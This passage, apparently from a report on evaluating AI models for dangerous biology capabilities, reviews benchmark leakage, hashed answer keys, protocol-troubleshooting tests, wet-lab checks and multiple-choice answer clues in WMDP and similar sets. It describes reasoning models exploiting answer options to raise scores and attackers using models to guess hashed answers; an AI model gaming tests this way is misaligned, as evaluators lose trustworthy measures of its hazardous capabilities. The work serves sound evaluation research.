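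Marker strings, also called canaries, help to detect leaks. The test-writers put the same long, random string in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it must have seen the string in training, because it couldn't have guessed the rest. If it can't, the questions may still have leaked, because the model may not have memorised the string or someone may have copied the questions into a forum post without the string.

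Private questions can also leak through the models' answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that never stored the text of its restricted questions, yet a check before release found 5,669 matches with that text across 198 files because the models had repeated the questions in their written reasoning. Publishing such reasoning from a test of hazardous knowledge could reveal the sensitive answers as well. Evaluators who want others to check their work may therefore have to share the raw records only with people who already have access to the questions.

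### Publishing only hashes of the answers

Bricman proposed a way to publish a sensitive test without its answers. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that is practically impossible to turn back into the text. Websites use the same method to check passwords without storing them. A "hashmark" works as follows:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes every answer together with its question.
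2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, and sends each expert the other experts' questions.
3. The experts answer the questions they feel confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
4. The auditor discards questions with too few answers or with hashes that don't match, and publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

To score a model, an evaluator hashes its answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash of the correct answer. The evaluator is never given the answer key in plain text. The method should also limit leakage, since training on the published file would expose a model to the questions but only to meaningless strings in place of the answers.

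The answers have to be unambiguous, because changing a single character changes the whole hash, so "carbon dioxide" and "CO2" would not match. They also have to be hard to guess. Anyone could solve a four-option question by hashing all four options, so a set like WMDP would have to change its format to use this method.

Bricman defends against guessing by making hashing slow. With the settings he suggests, one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker with a list of 10,000 possible answers would need up to a week per question on one core, or less than two hours on a hundred cores. An honest evaluator testing one model on 1,273 questions would need about 21 hours on one core.

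Language models make guessing much more efficient. If the right answer is among a model's 100 best guesses, an attacker can find it in at most 100 minutes on one core, because the hash confirms which guess is correct. Bricman replies that a model that gets this close already has part of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make attacks difficult enough to be unattractive, not impossible. This reply is reasonable when the answer is only slightly sensitive. It is much less reassuring when confirming a single answer would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, and it becomes weaker as models improve.

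The questions remain public, and they can draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests hiding the important ones among less sensitive decoys, but this makes scores harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and miss every important question, or score 10% and get all the important ones right. A developer can also lie about its result. Bricman hoped cryptographic proofs might one day show that a particular model earned its score, but the tools were at an early stage in 2023.

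Later proposals have used cryptography more to protect the integrity of tests and scores than to hide dangerous answers. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends that organisers encrypt an exam and publish a hash of the encrypted file in advance, so anyone can later check that they didn't change the questions. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain to make companies' reported scores easier to verify. *QuArch* encrypts its answers on disk and decrypts them only in memory during marking. This keeps them out of training data, but anyone who can run the marking software must be trusted with the key.

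Encryption works with answers of any length because the marker eventually sees the text. A hash can check the name of a compound but not advice about why an experiment failed, because two good virologists would word that advice differently.

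## Making short questions stand in for practical work

A question that takes a few minutes to answer can't reproduce a laboratory project that takes weeks, so test-writers look for a small part of the project that is hard for the same reasons as the whole. Most have chosen troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. A troubleshooting problem fits on a page. Experiments also fail often, and someone who can't diagnose the failures probably won't finish the project, however much biology they know.

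Some tests replace practical work with short questions and also substitute a harmless subject for the hazardous one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes one that Meta built with outside experts. They chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for obtaining and growing them. Including variants for different conditions, there were 60 full protocols, which Meta turned into 400 multiple-choice questions, such as identifying a missing step. The four models in the report scored between 44% and 51%. To infer from such a score that a model could help with a dangerous organism, Meta has to assume that the harmless organism is similar enough and that a model that can fill in one step can handle the rest.

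### Errors planted in protocols

In July 2024, FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions meant to measure whether models can do research tasks. As Rodriques points out in *LAB-Bench* (2024), most science tests at the time measured knowledge. LAB-Bench covers tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, covers troubleshooting. To write a ProtocolQA question, the writers take a published protocol, change or delete a step, and describe the poor result that would follow. The model then chooses the correction from a list.

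A harmless version might use a yoghurt recipe. In the original, the cook heats the milk, lets it cool until lukewarm, stirs in some live yoghurt and keeps the mixture warm overnight. The test-writer deletes the cooling step and adds that the milk was still liquid in the morning. The correct answer is to let the milk cool before adding the yoghurt, because very hot milk kills the bacteria.

FutureHouse used multiple choice because, in 2024, it didn't trust models to mark free answers. Rodriques concedes that the format lets models earn some marks by elimination. The set is also small. Meta's version had 82 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

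BioLP-bench, also from 2024, uses open-ended questions about protocols for 11 laboratory techniques. Each altered protocol contains a mistake that would ruin the experiment, along with changes that make no difference. The model has to find the mistake and explain it in its own words, and another model marks the answer. The harmless changes make the test harder for a model that merely remembers the published protocol, since not every departure from it is an error.

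ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench seem to measure the same skill, but their results differ a lot. Human experts scored about 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, although the ProtocolQA group had PhDs and the BioLP-bench group were graduate students. GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7%. One possible reason is that ProtocolQA is multiple choice, so a model can improve its score by ruling out some of the options, which it can't do on BioLP-bench. A developer could describe either test as "protocol troubleshooting", and its choice of test could greatly change how its model appears to compare with others.

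### Looking up the correct protocol

Ho and Berg object that an attacker could get the correct published protocol, so it isn't clear what a model demonstrates by repairing a damaged copy. They also doubt that errors added for a test resemble the ones people make.

The objection is convincing if the skill is restoring the text, which anyone could do by comparing the two versions. It is weaker against troubleshooting in general, because people with a correct protocol still fail. A cook with the right yoghurt recipe may misjudge the temperature of the milk, and rereading the recipe won't reveal that. But this also means that planted errors are easier to find than real ones, because a model can detect a missing cooling step from the text, while the cook would believe they had followed the recipe.

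One response is to use protocols that nobody can look up. For TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, adding realistic mistakes such as poor mixing technique. Twelve other experts with PhDs provided the baseline. Using such protocols addresses the look-up objection and makes leakage less likely, but the scientists still invented the errors.

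LAB-Bench changed in a similar way. Laurent describes ProtocolQA2 as having 125 open-ended questions, with longer protocols, some of them unpublished. Some questions require the model to find the error in a PDF. Across the task types that LAB-Bench and its successor both cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version. Laurent attributes the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic settings. Because the questions also changed, the comparison can't show how much multiple choice inflated the old scores.

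Other test-writers collect real problems. *LabCompiler* (2026) combines planted errors with errors that experts found in protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. The model has to repair each protocol without a list of answers to choose from, and leave the correct parts alone. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory software company Benchling, uses changes that scientists made to published protocols while doing experiments. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, the company's president, Singhal, says the benchmark draws on thousands of experiments.

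*K-Bench* (2026) notes that this realism means there is no clean answer key. A scientist's change might have been one of several that would have worked, or it might not have helped at all. A marking guide based on that change could penalise a model for a different suggestion that is just as good.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is stricter about the look-up problem. It excludes any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

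SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the group wrote its test. They recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six. They wanted problems from the virologists' own laboratory work, and 68 virologists sent in more than 500 questions. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, non-experts tried to answer the questions with web search. More than a third of the questions failed at one of these stages. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

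Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the multi-select version, the model picks the true statements from a list of four to ten. A kitchen equivalent might show a photograph of grainy yoghurt under a layer of clear liquid, a problem that someone who has made a lot of yoghurt would recognise at a glance. The true statements would be that the yoghurt fermented for too long or at too high a temperature, and that the next batch should come out of the warm place sooner. The false ones might be that the milk needed sugar and that the cook should boil the yoghurt again.

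The questions cover virology methods that could be misused and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Researchers use all the techniques in the test every day as standard methods for beneficial work, and SecureBio says that the score does not in itself measure hazard.

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they said they knew best. The virologists could use the internet and still averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person was given, and o3 did better than 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024, more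 than a year before the test was published.

This is a much better baseline than most tests have. The questions suited the experts, and o3 was compared with them on the same questions. By contrast, Rodriques admits that many of the people who took LAB-Bench's 41 hardest cloning problems didn't think the problems were worth their time, so their scores may be unreasonably low.

One misjudged statement loses the whole mark, so the virologists' score of 22.1% understates how often they judge individual statements correctly. On questions with seven statements, the middle of the range, it corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly if the errors are independent. The model's 43.8% corresponds to about 89%. The model is still clearly better, but the scoring makes its lead of eight percentage points on individual statements look like a doubling.

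The answer key is also the agreed view of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus, and that models do well because their training data contains the views of so many experts. It also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and some of these may be errors in the key. Such errors hardly matter when models score 20%, but they become a serious problem once models know the subject better than the people marking their answers.

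### What the virology questions leave out

SecureBio designed the test to capture tacit knowledge, which it suggests models have pieced together from papers, online forums and patents. Ho and Berg prefer the test to WMDP partly because of this focus. But they distinguish knowledge that people can put into words from physical skill gained only by practice. A written question can test whether a model recognises a contaminated sample in a photograph, but not whether anyone can handle a sample without contaminating it.

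Ho and Berg also think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill. In their reading, expert discussions of the risks from synthetic viruses treat it as one of several obstacles, without singling it out. On that view, a high score on a written test of tacit knowledge should still raise estimates of the risk, though by less than a successful experiment would.

Another objection is that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner up to the point where they get stuck, and that the test covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without help. This may be true, but the test doesn't check it, because a virologist has already chosen the relevant details and, in most questions, supplied the picture. Cai points out in *The State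 and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test also covers only single-turn conversations. The model never has to ask a follow-up question or notice that the user has left something out.

xAI added safeguards to its models because of these results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had participated, nearly all expected that a model this good would speed up their research, but none of them was using one.

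### Later question sets

SecureBio released a second version of the virology test in July 2026, with 279 questions, and has written related tests in the same multi-select format. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, ran all three in 2026, along with the free-answer World-Class Biology test. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* covers 13 models with publicly available weights:

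| Test | Text-only questions | Human reference | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The table's human figure for virology is the experts' average score on the text-only questions. For the other tests, Reflection reports only that the human figure is higher than the median expert's score or, for World-Class Biology, the average expert's. The real gaps between models and experts on those tests may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

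Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, well above the experts. But the tests can't reliably rank the leading models. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, and only one point separates the top five. Beam came first on the pathogen test, tied for third in virology, and came eighth in molecular biology. It might be unusually good with pathogens, or the differences in rank might mostly be chance.

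The World-Class Biology questions belong to 46 research scenarios and call for long written answers. In Reflection's tests, a jury of three models marked each answer by majority vote. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had models write entire protocols for common laboratory techniques, which is closer to the help someone would want from a model than picking statements from a list. They automated the marking because experts are slow and expensive. However, a marker can only judge whether a protocol looks right, and even a good scientist sometimes has to run an experiment to find out whether it works.

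### Agentic tasks and a laboratory check

In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues replaced questions with tasks that a model completes using software tools. In one, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join to form a longer one. In another, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot mix the ingredients and join the pieces. Software then checks whether the program runs, uses the right volumes and incubates the mixture correctly. A third task concerns DNA suppliers' security checks, and the researchers have not published its instructions.

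The humans in the comparison were biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming experience. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. On the DNA design task, the 12 experts averaged 33%, while the eight models averaged between 70% and 100%. On the robot task, nine experts averaged 20%, while the models averaged between 51% and 100%.

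These gaps probably exaggerate the models' advantage in biology. Experts would normally design the DNA with a dedicated program or by hand, but here they had to write code, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also changed the tasks after testing the experts. The experts' instructions contained more hints, while the models later received the manual that the experts had been able to find online. The scores also exclude refusals, and three Claude models refused at least half of the DNA design problems.

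The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a standard commercial kit and the harmless DNA that comes with it. A person showed the model photographs of the robot and told it where the ingredients were. When a program failed to load, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction, but made no other changes. The model corrected each error on its first attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

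Unlike a question set, this result shows that the model's instructions worked on physical material, at least for a simple procedure with a robot and a cooperative assistant. But three successes are weak evidence of how often the method works. If the true success rate were only 37%, three attempts in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty.

### From single steps to a whole workflow

Liu and colleagues recommend building tests around the successive steps of one pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing all of it. The simplest estimate comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step. For ten steps at 90% each, the result is

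0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each step of a ten-step workflow would complete the whole workflow only about a third of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete the workflow 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Small improvements near the top of the scale therefore matter more than they seem to, and evaluators could miss most of this change if they have dismissed a test as nearly saturated.

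The calculation assumes the steps are independent, and they rarely are. Failures often have a shared cause, such as a careless worker or a bad batch of material. Suppose four-fifths of attempts are careful and succeed at each step 99% of the time, while the rest are careless and succeed only 54% of the time. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average, but 72% of attempts get through all ten steps, because the failures are concentrated in the careless ones. In this case, multiplying the averages makes the model look much less capable than it is.

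Scores on written questions can overstate practical ability because mistakes carry over from one step to the next. A written question describes a situation in which every earlier step was done properly, but in a laboratory each step starts with whatever the last one produced. If a sample is contaminated early on and nobody notices, all the later work may be wasted, even if a model would score 90% on questions about each later step.

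People can also retry a step that fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success, one independent retry raises that to 99%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows the effect of retries on the DNA design task, where Beam passed 82% of its completed attempts but solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries.

Retries help less when failures have a shared cause. If half of the failures come from a false belief that the model repeats every time, and a second try fixes all the others, the success rate reaches only 95% per step and 60% over ten steps. The person also has to notice a failure before retrying. A faulty program produces an error message in seconds, whereas a failed experiment may take days to detect and use up scarce material.

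Depending on these assumptions, the same 90% scores could mean that the workflow nearly always succeeds or that it usually fails. Only a test of the whole workflow can show which is true. Hong and colleagues measured this directly in the wet-lab trial, where 5.2% of participants with AI finished the core tasks, about the same as in the comparison group.

### Why cyber tests moved faster

Testing a whole workflow is much easier in computer security. A practice computer is a real computer, and evaluators can copy it, let a model attack it and reset it afterwards. Early tests such as CyberMetric and CTIBench mostly measured knowledge of security and of known threats. Evaluators have since moved towards hacking exercises, including those in Cybench, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text proves that the attack worked, so nobody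 has to judge whether a written plan was plausible.

In larger exercises, the model attacks a simulated network and must use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. Mistakes carry over and the model can retry, much as in a real attack, so evaluators don't have to guess how the steps combine. The main remaining gap is between the simulated network and a real one, which may have people watching for intruders. Knowledge questions add little once these results are available. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra depends on finding and exploiting unknown flaws, an ability that a multiple-choice score could not establish.

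### What developers report now

For biology, developers still rely heavily on written questions. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers have also been adding agentic tasks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results from ABC-Bench in their model documentation.

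Beam's 2026 report is a good example of the current mix of question sets and other tests. Its biology tests include the four question sets in the table above, two ABC-Bench tasks, a test of how the model responds to biological requests, and the uplift trial. Reflection says that the molecular biology score doesn't establish whether Beam can complete a laboratory workflow. It gives a similar warning about the DNA design task, since software checked the designs and nobody assembled them in a laboratory.

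## Whether a score reflects knowledge or test-taking

A model can use clues in the answer options to choose the right one without knowing the subject. The guessing formula given earlier doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that a model with no knowledge picks at random. On WMDP's biology questions, such a model might score close to 50% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing.

### How options give answers away

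Here is a careless question about bread:

What does salt do in bread dough?

- A. It always kills the yeast.
- B. It turns the dough brown.
- C. It slows the yeast and tightens the gluten, which may help the loaf hold its shape.
- D. It melts.

Someone who has never baked would probably choose C. It is the longest option, and true statements often need more detail and qualification than false ones. It also contains "may", whereas A contains "always", and sweeping claims are usually false. Most people could rule out B and D.

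*FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) documents these clues in a harmless subject. In the first version, the correct option was the longest in over 55% of questions. All 49 uses of "always" were in wrong options, and all 13 uses of "may" were in right ones. The developers lengthened 136 wrong options, added "may" to 13 of them, and replaced "always" with words like "invariably". Those words mean the same thing, so the last change probably did little to hide the clue from a language model. The longest option is still correct 43.2% of the time. The developers note that always picking it would give more wrong answers than right ones, but it would still beat chance by 18 percentage points.

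Test-writers can look for such clues without using an AI model. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video-understanding tests, applies simple rules to each question. One rule picks the longest option, another picks the shortest, and others pick the option that shares the most words with the question, the one least like the other options, or the one most like them. If any rule scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the correct answers.

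Models do respond to these clues. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. When the options were hard to tell apart, the models used an option's length as a sign of correctness, and this often outweighed the picture's content.

### The clues in WMDP

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Options such as "all of the above" and "both A and B" are correct most of the time. The small model they tested, Google's gemma-2b-it, tended to choose these regardless of the other options. It even chose "all of the above" when they moved it to the top of the list.

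That model scored 44.0%, only two points more than it would have scored by always picking the longest option. To test for knowledge more strictly, Farrell and colleagues gave it every question with the options in all 24 possible orders. It answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly in every order. When they showed it only the options, without the question, it still answered 39 of those 172 correctly in all 24 orders. Shuffling the options catches lucky guesses and a bias toward a particular letter, but not correct answers that come from clues in the wording.

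O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the longest-option figure at 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. They also gave three larger models the answer options for every question without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. On 405 questions (31.8% of the set), all three models chose the right answer.

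Luck can't explain this. If three models guessed at random, all three would get the same question right only about 20 times. Even with these scores, that would happen only about 180 times if the models' successes were unrelated. Leakage is also unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's result, since its reported training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

Suppose a model has no relevant knowledge but can use the clues in those 405 questions. If it guesses on the other 868, it will get about a quarter of them right, so its score will be

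(405 + 868/4) / 1,273 = 622 / 1,273 ≈ 49%.

An evaluator who corrected that score for blind guessing would conclude that the model knows about 32% of the material, when it knows none.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. Using only this subset can change how models compare. In the Code World Model comparison described earlier, the new model scored 78.1% on the biology questions and the best existing model scored 86.4%. If both models got all 405 removed questions right, their scores on the remaining questions would be about 68% and 80%, so the gap would grow from 8 points to 12.

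WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have a similar problem, though the evidence is thin. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports on 21 questions where an attack on an unlearned model raised its accuracy. The correct option was the longest in 52% of them, compared with one in seven of the questions where the attack didn't help. One of the 21 asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the correct answer is that it sets a maximum length.

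### Clues that take knowledge to use

A model that answers without seeing the question may still be using its knowledge of the subject. Given only the options from the earlier question about dough that didn't rise, a model could work out what the question was, then use what it knows about yeast to pick the likeliest cause. It would then have more or less answered the original question.

A model that sees only the answer options may pick the right one through a shortcut or by inferring the missing question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *BenchMarker*. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judged whether the guess matched the original. They counted a question as having a shortcut only if the models found the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA,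 a test about common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

The 6% figure may be too low, because a model could reconstruct the question and still choose an answer because it was the longest. The judging is also imperfect, since the best judge model agreed with human labels only 82% of the time. But the drop is so large that a high score without the questions is by itself clearly poor evidence of shortcuts.

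Balepur and colleagues didn't examine WMDP, but an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives some idea of what they would have found. O'Brien's team trained one small model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had filtered out text about hazardous biology. Both models saw the full questions:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
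| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Removing the biology lowered the score on the 405 questions by 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 on the other questions, so some of the 405 must measure knowledge rather than only skill at taking tests. Clues also matter, since the filtered model still did far better on these questions than on the rest.

The 49% figure could therefore be too high or too low. A model with no relevant knowledge would probably miss some of the 405 questions, but it might also use clues to answer some of the other 868, as Llama 3.3 presumably did when it scored 54.7% without seeing any questions. Using only the robust subset is a sensible precaution, though it discards some good questions along with the bad.

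### Why harder options don't solve the problem

Another possible fix is to write more wrong options or more convincing ones. MMLU-Pro used a language model to help raise the number of options per question in the general-knowledge test MMLU from four to ten.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options from questions that weren't in its training data. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's longer lists of options made blind guessing harder but gave the trained model more clues. These scores measure how well a model could exploit the options, rather than what models normally do. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

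The new options also introduced mistakes. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. For a question about a change in atomic number, the right answer was "zero", and a supposedly wrong option was "does not change".

### Asking without the options

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method they call answer matching, which removes the answer options altogether. The model being tested sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer, which it can do without knowing whether the answer is true.

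They tried it first on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-text answers reliably. They scored one small model's work in several ways and measured how well each method agreed with the program, question by question. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| How the answers were scored | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
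| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Evaluator ranks options by probability, without showing them | 0.07 |
| Large model marks the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small model compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |

About 85% of the disagreements under multiple choice were cases where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself.

Two of the other results matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. Multi-select questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, mostly require judging each statement separately, which makes elimination harder but is still easier than coming up with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of WMDP, keeping 1,076 of the biology questions, that hides the options from the model and ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. This prevents the model from comparing options, but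 the 0.07 suggests that the method may be a poor guide to what a model could say when asked. That figure comes from mathematics, where a model usually needs to work through a problem before answering, so the method may do better on biology facts.

For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 responses from four models on each of two tests. The best models at matching agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, models' scores dropped by over 20% without the options, and the best model scored 60%. Some models also changed rank. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to check.

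But many questions, such as "Which of these is the most useful?", make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, which left less than half of the original set. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several possibilities.

### Models that reason about the options

Models that write out their reasoning can benefit more from answer options, because they can check whether each one works. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks in five formats. In some formats, the model saw the options before reasoning, and in others it saw them only afterwards or not at all. They also tried showing the options without the question, and replacing some options with "none of the above".

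Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options first than when they answered freely. Some of this is ordinary guessing, which Raman and colleagues subtract. If a model answers a share F of the questions correctly in free text and a share M with k options, its extra gain from the options is

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k].

A model that gets 50% in free text should get 62.5% on four-option versions of the same questions if it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If it gets 85%, the other 22.5 points come from using the options in some other way.

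One innocent explanation is that models work out a nearly right answer and pick the closest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. However, they marked the free-text answers with fixed rules that required the right number or an equivalent formula. Such rules can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the gap between scores with and without options may be somewhat exaggerated.

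Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Withholding the options until then would be a simple fix, but it is hard to enforce on a reasoning model, which can start reasoning again once the options appear. Replacing some options, including some correct ones, with "none of the above" lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points.

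### Pooling the answers

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, propose a way to keep multiple choice while making elimination much harder. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator takes several questions about the same passage or topic, for example five with four options each.
2. The evaluator shuffles all their options into one list, in this case of 20.
3. The model matches every question with an option, using each option no more than once.
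4. The evaluator compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions in their usual form.

Pooling the answer options from five four-option questions into one list makes elimination harder. For example, one question might be about why the dough didn't rise and another about why the crust burned. A model that has learned that heat kills yeast can still find the right answer to the first question in the longer list. But if it chose that answer only because the other three options were implausible, it now also has to rule out "the oven was too hot", a sensible answer to the question about the crust. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the model gained from elimination. Pooling also reduces the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

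Eltahir and colleagues tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model did worse with pooled answers. The size of the loss varied widely, as these results from a reading test (QuALITY) and a science test (GPQA) show:

| Test and model | Usual accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash (strongest) | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.03 |
| QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.24 |
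| GPQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash (strongest) | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.08 |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 0.655 | 0.508 | 0.15 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B (weakest) | 0.311 | 0.299 | 0.01 |

When the researchers filled the 20-option list with answers to unrelated questions, every model did at least as well on the reading test as it had in the usual format, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop in scores. A few of the lost points may be unfair, though, because an option written for one question can happen to answer another. A check by three models flagged this problem in 7.5% of the reading questions.

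On the reading test, ordinary multiple choice inflated the weak models' scores much more than the strong models'. Pooling widened the gap between the best and worst models from 0.25 to 0.46. The pattern doesn't hold for GPQA, where the weakest model's score barely fell because it was already close to chance. Elimination seems to help most when a model knows enough to reject bad options but not enough to recognise the right one.

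The results of Raman and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since their largest gains were among big models and reasoning models. But the two studies tested models under different conditions. Eltahir and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so their strong models had little chance to work backwards from the options. Pooling also leaves the right answer in the list, where a reasoning model could still test it. A strong reasoning model's score may therefore still have this problem, even if pooling barely changes that model's score when it answers directly.

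For WMDP, where strong models score above 80%, the reading test is probably the better comparison, and weak models' scores are likely to be the most inflated. A small model might then seem to know a worrying amount about biological weapons when it is mostly good at exams. Inflated scores for older, weaker models can also hide a real difference between them and a new model, which makes it easier for a developer to argue that the new model adds little to what is already available. *FormationEval* argues that comparisons remain valid because clues affect all models equally, but the pooling results contradict this.

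Pooling also allows evaluators to remove correct answers and test whether a model still gives an answer. When two of every five answers were removed from the reading test, seven of the eight models with public weights still answered at least 87% of the affected questions, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Someone relying on such a model for advice might get the best of several bad answers without warning.

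### Open-ended questions with a marking guide

Answer matching suits questions with one short answer. Grading advice about a failed experiment requires a fuller marking guide, and AISI was using such guides by 2024. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the institute's method. The questions call for answers of 100 to 400 words and resemble what a particular kind of user might ask, including any mistaken beliefs. Question writers try to avoid questions that sound like an exam or that a quick web search would answer.

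Each question has a guide that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. For the failed dough, an answer that identified the hot milk as the cause but didn't explain how to save the batch might get partial credit. Partial credit shows when a model is getting close, which a pass-or-fail mark would hide. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the writers revise the questions and guides together, usually two or three times.

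The institute typically collects five answers to each question and averages the marks, because a model's answers to the same question can vary in quality. It reports one score for all questions and another for only those the model tried to answer, which distinguishes refusals from lack of knowledge.

A language model does most of the marking. It receives the question, the guide and the answer, reasons about them, and chooses one of four grades: correct, partly correct, incorrect or no answer. It is instructed to accept synonyms but not to give credit for anything outside the guide. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that improving these instructions helped more than anything else they tried, including having the model grade each answer several times and taking the most common grade.

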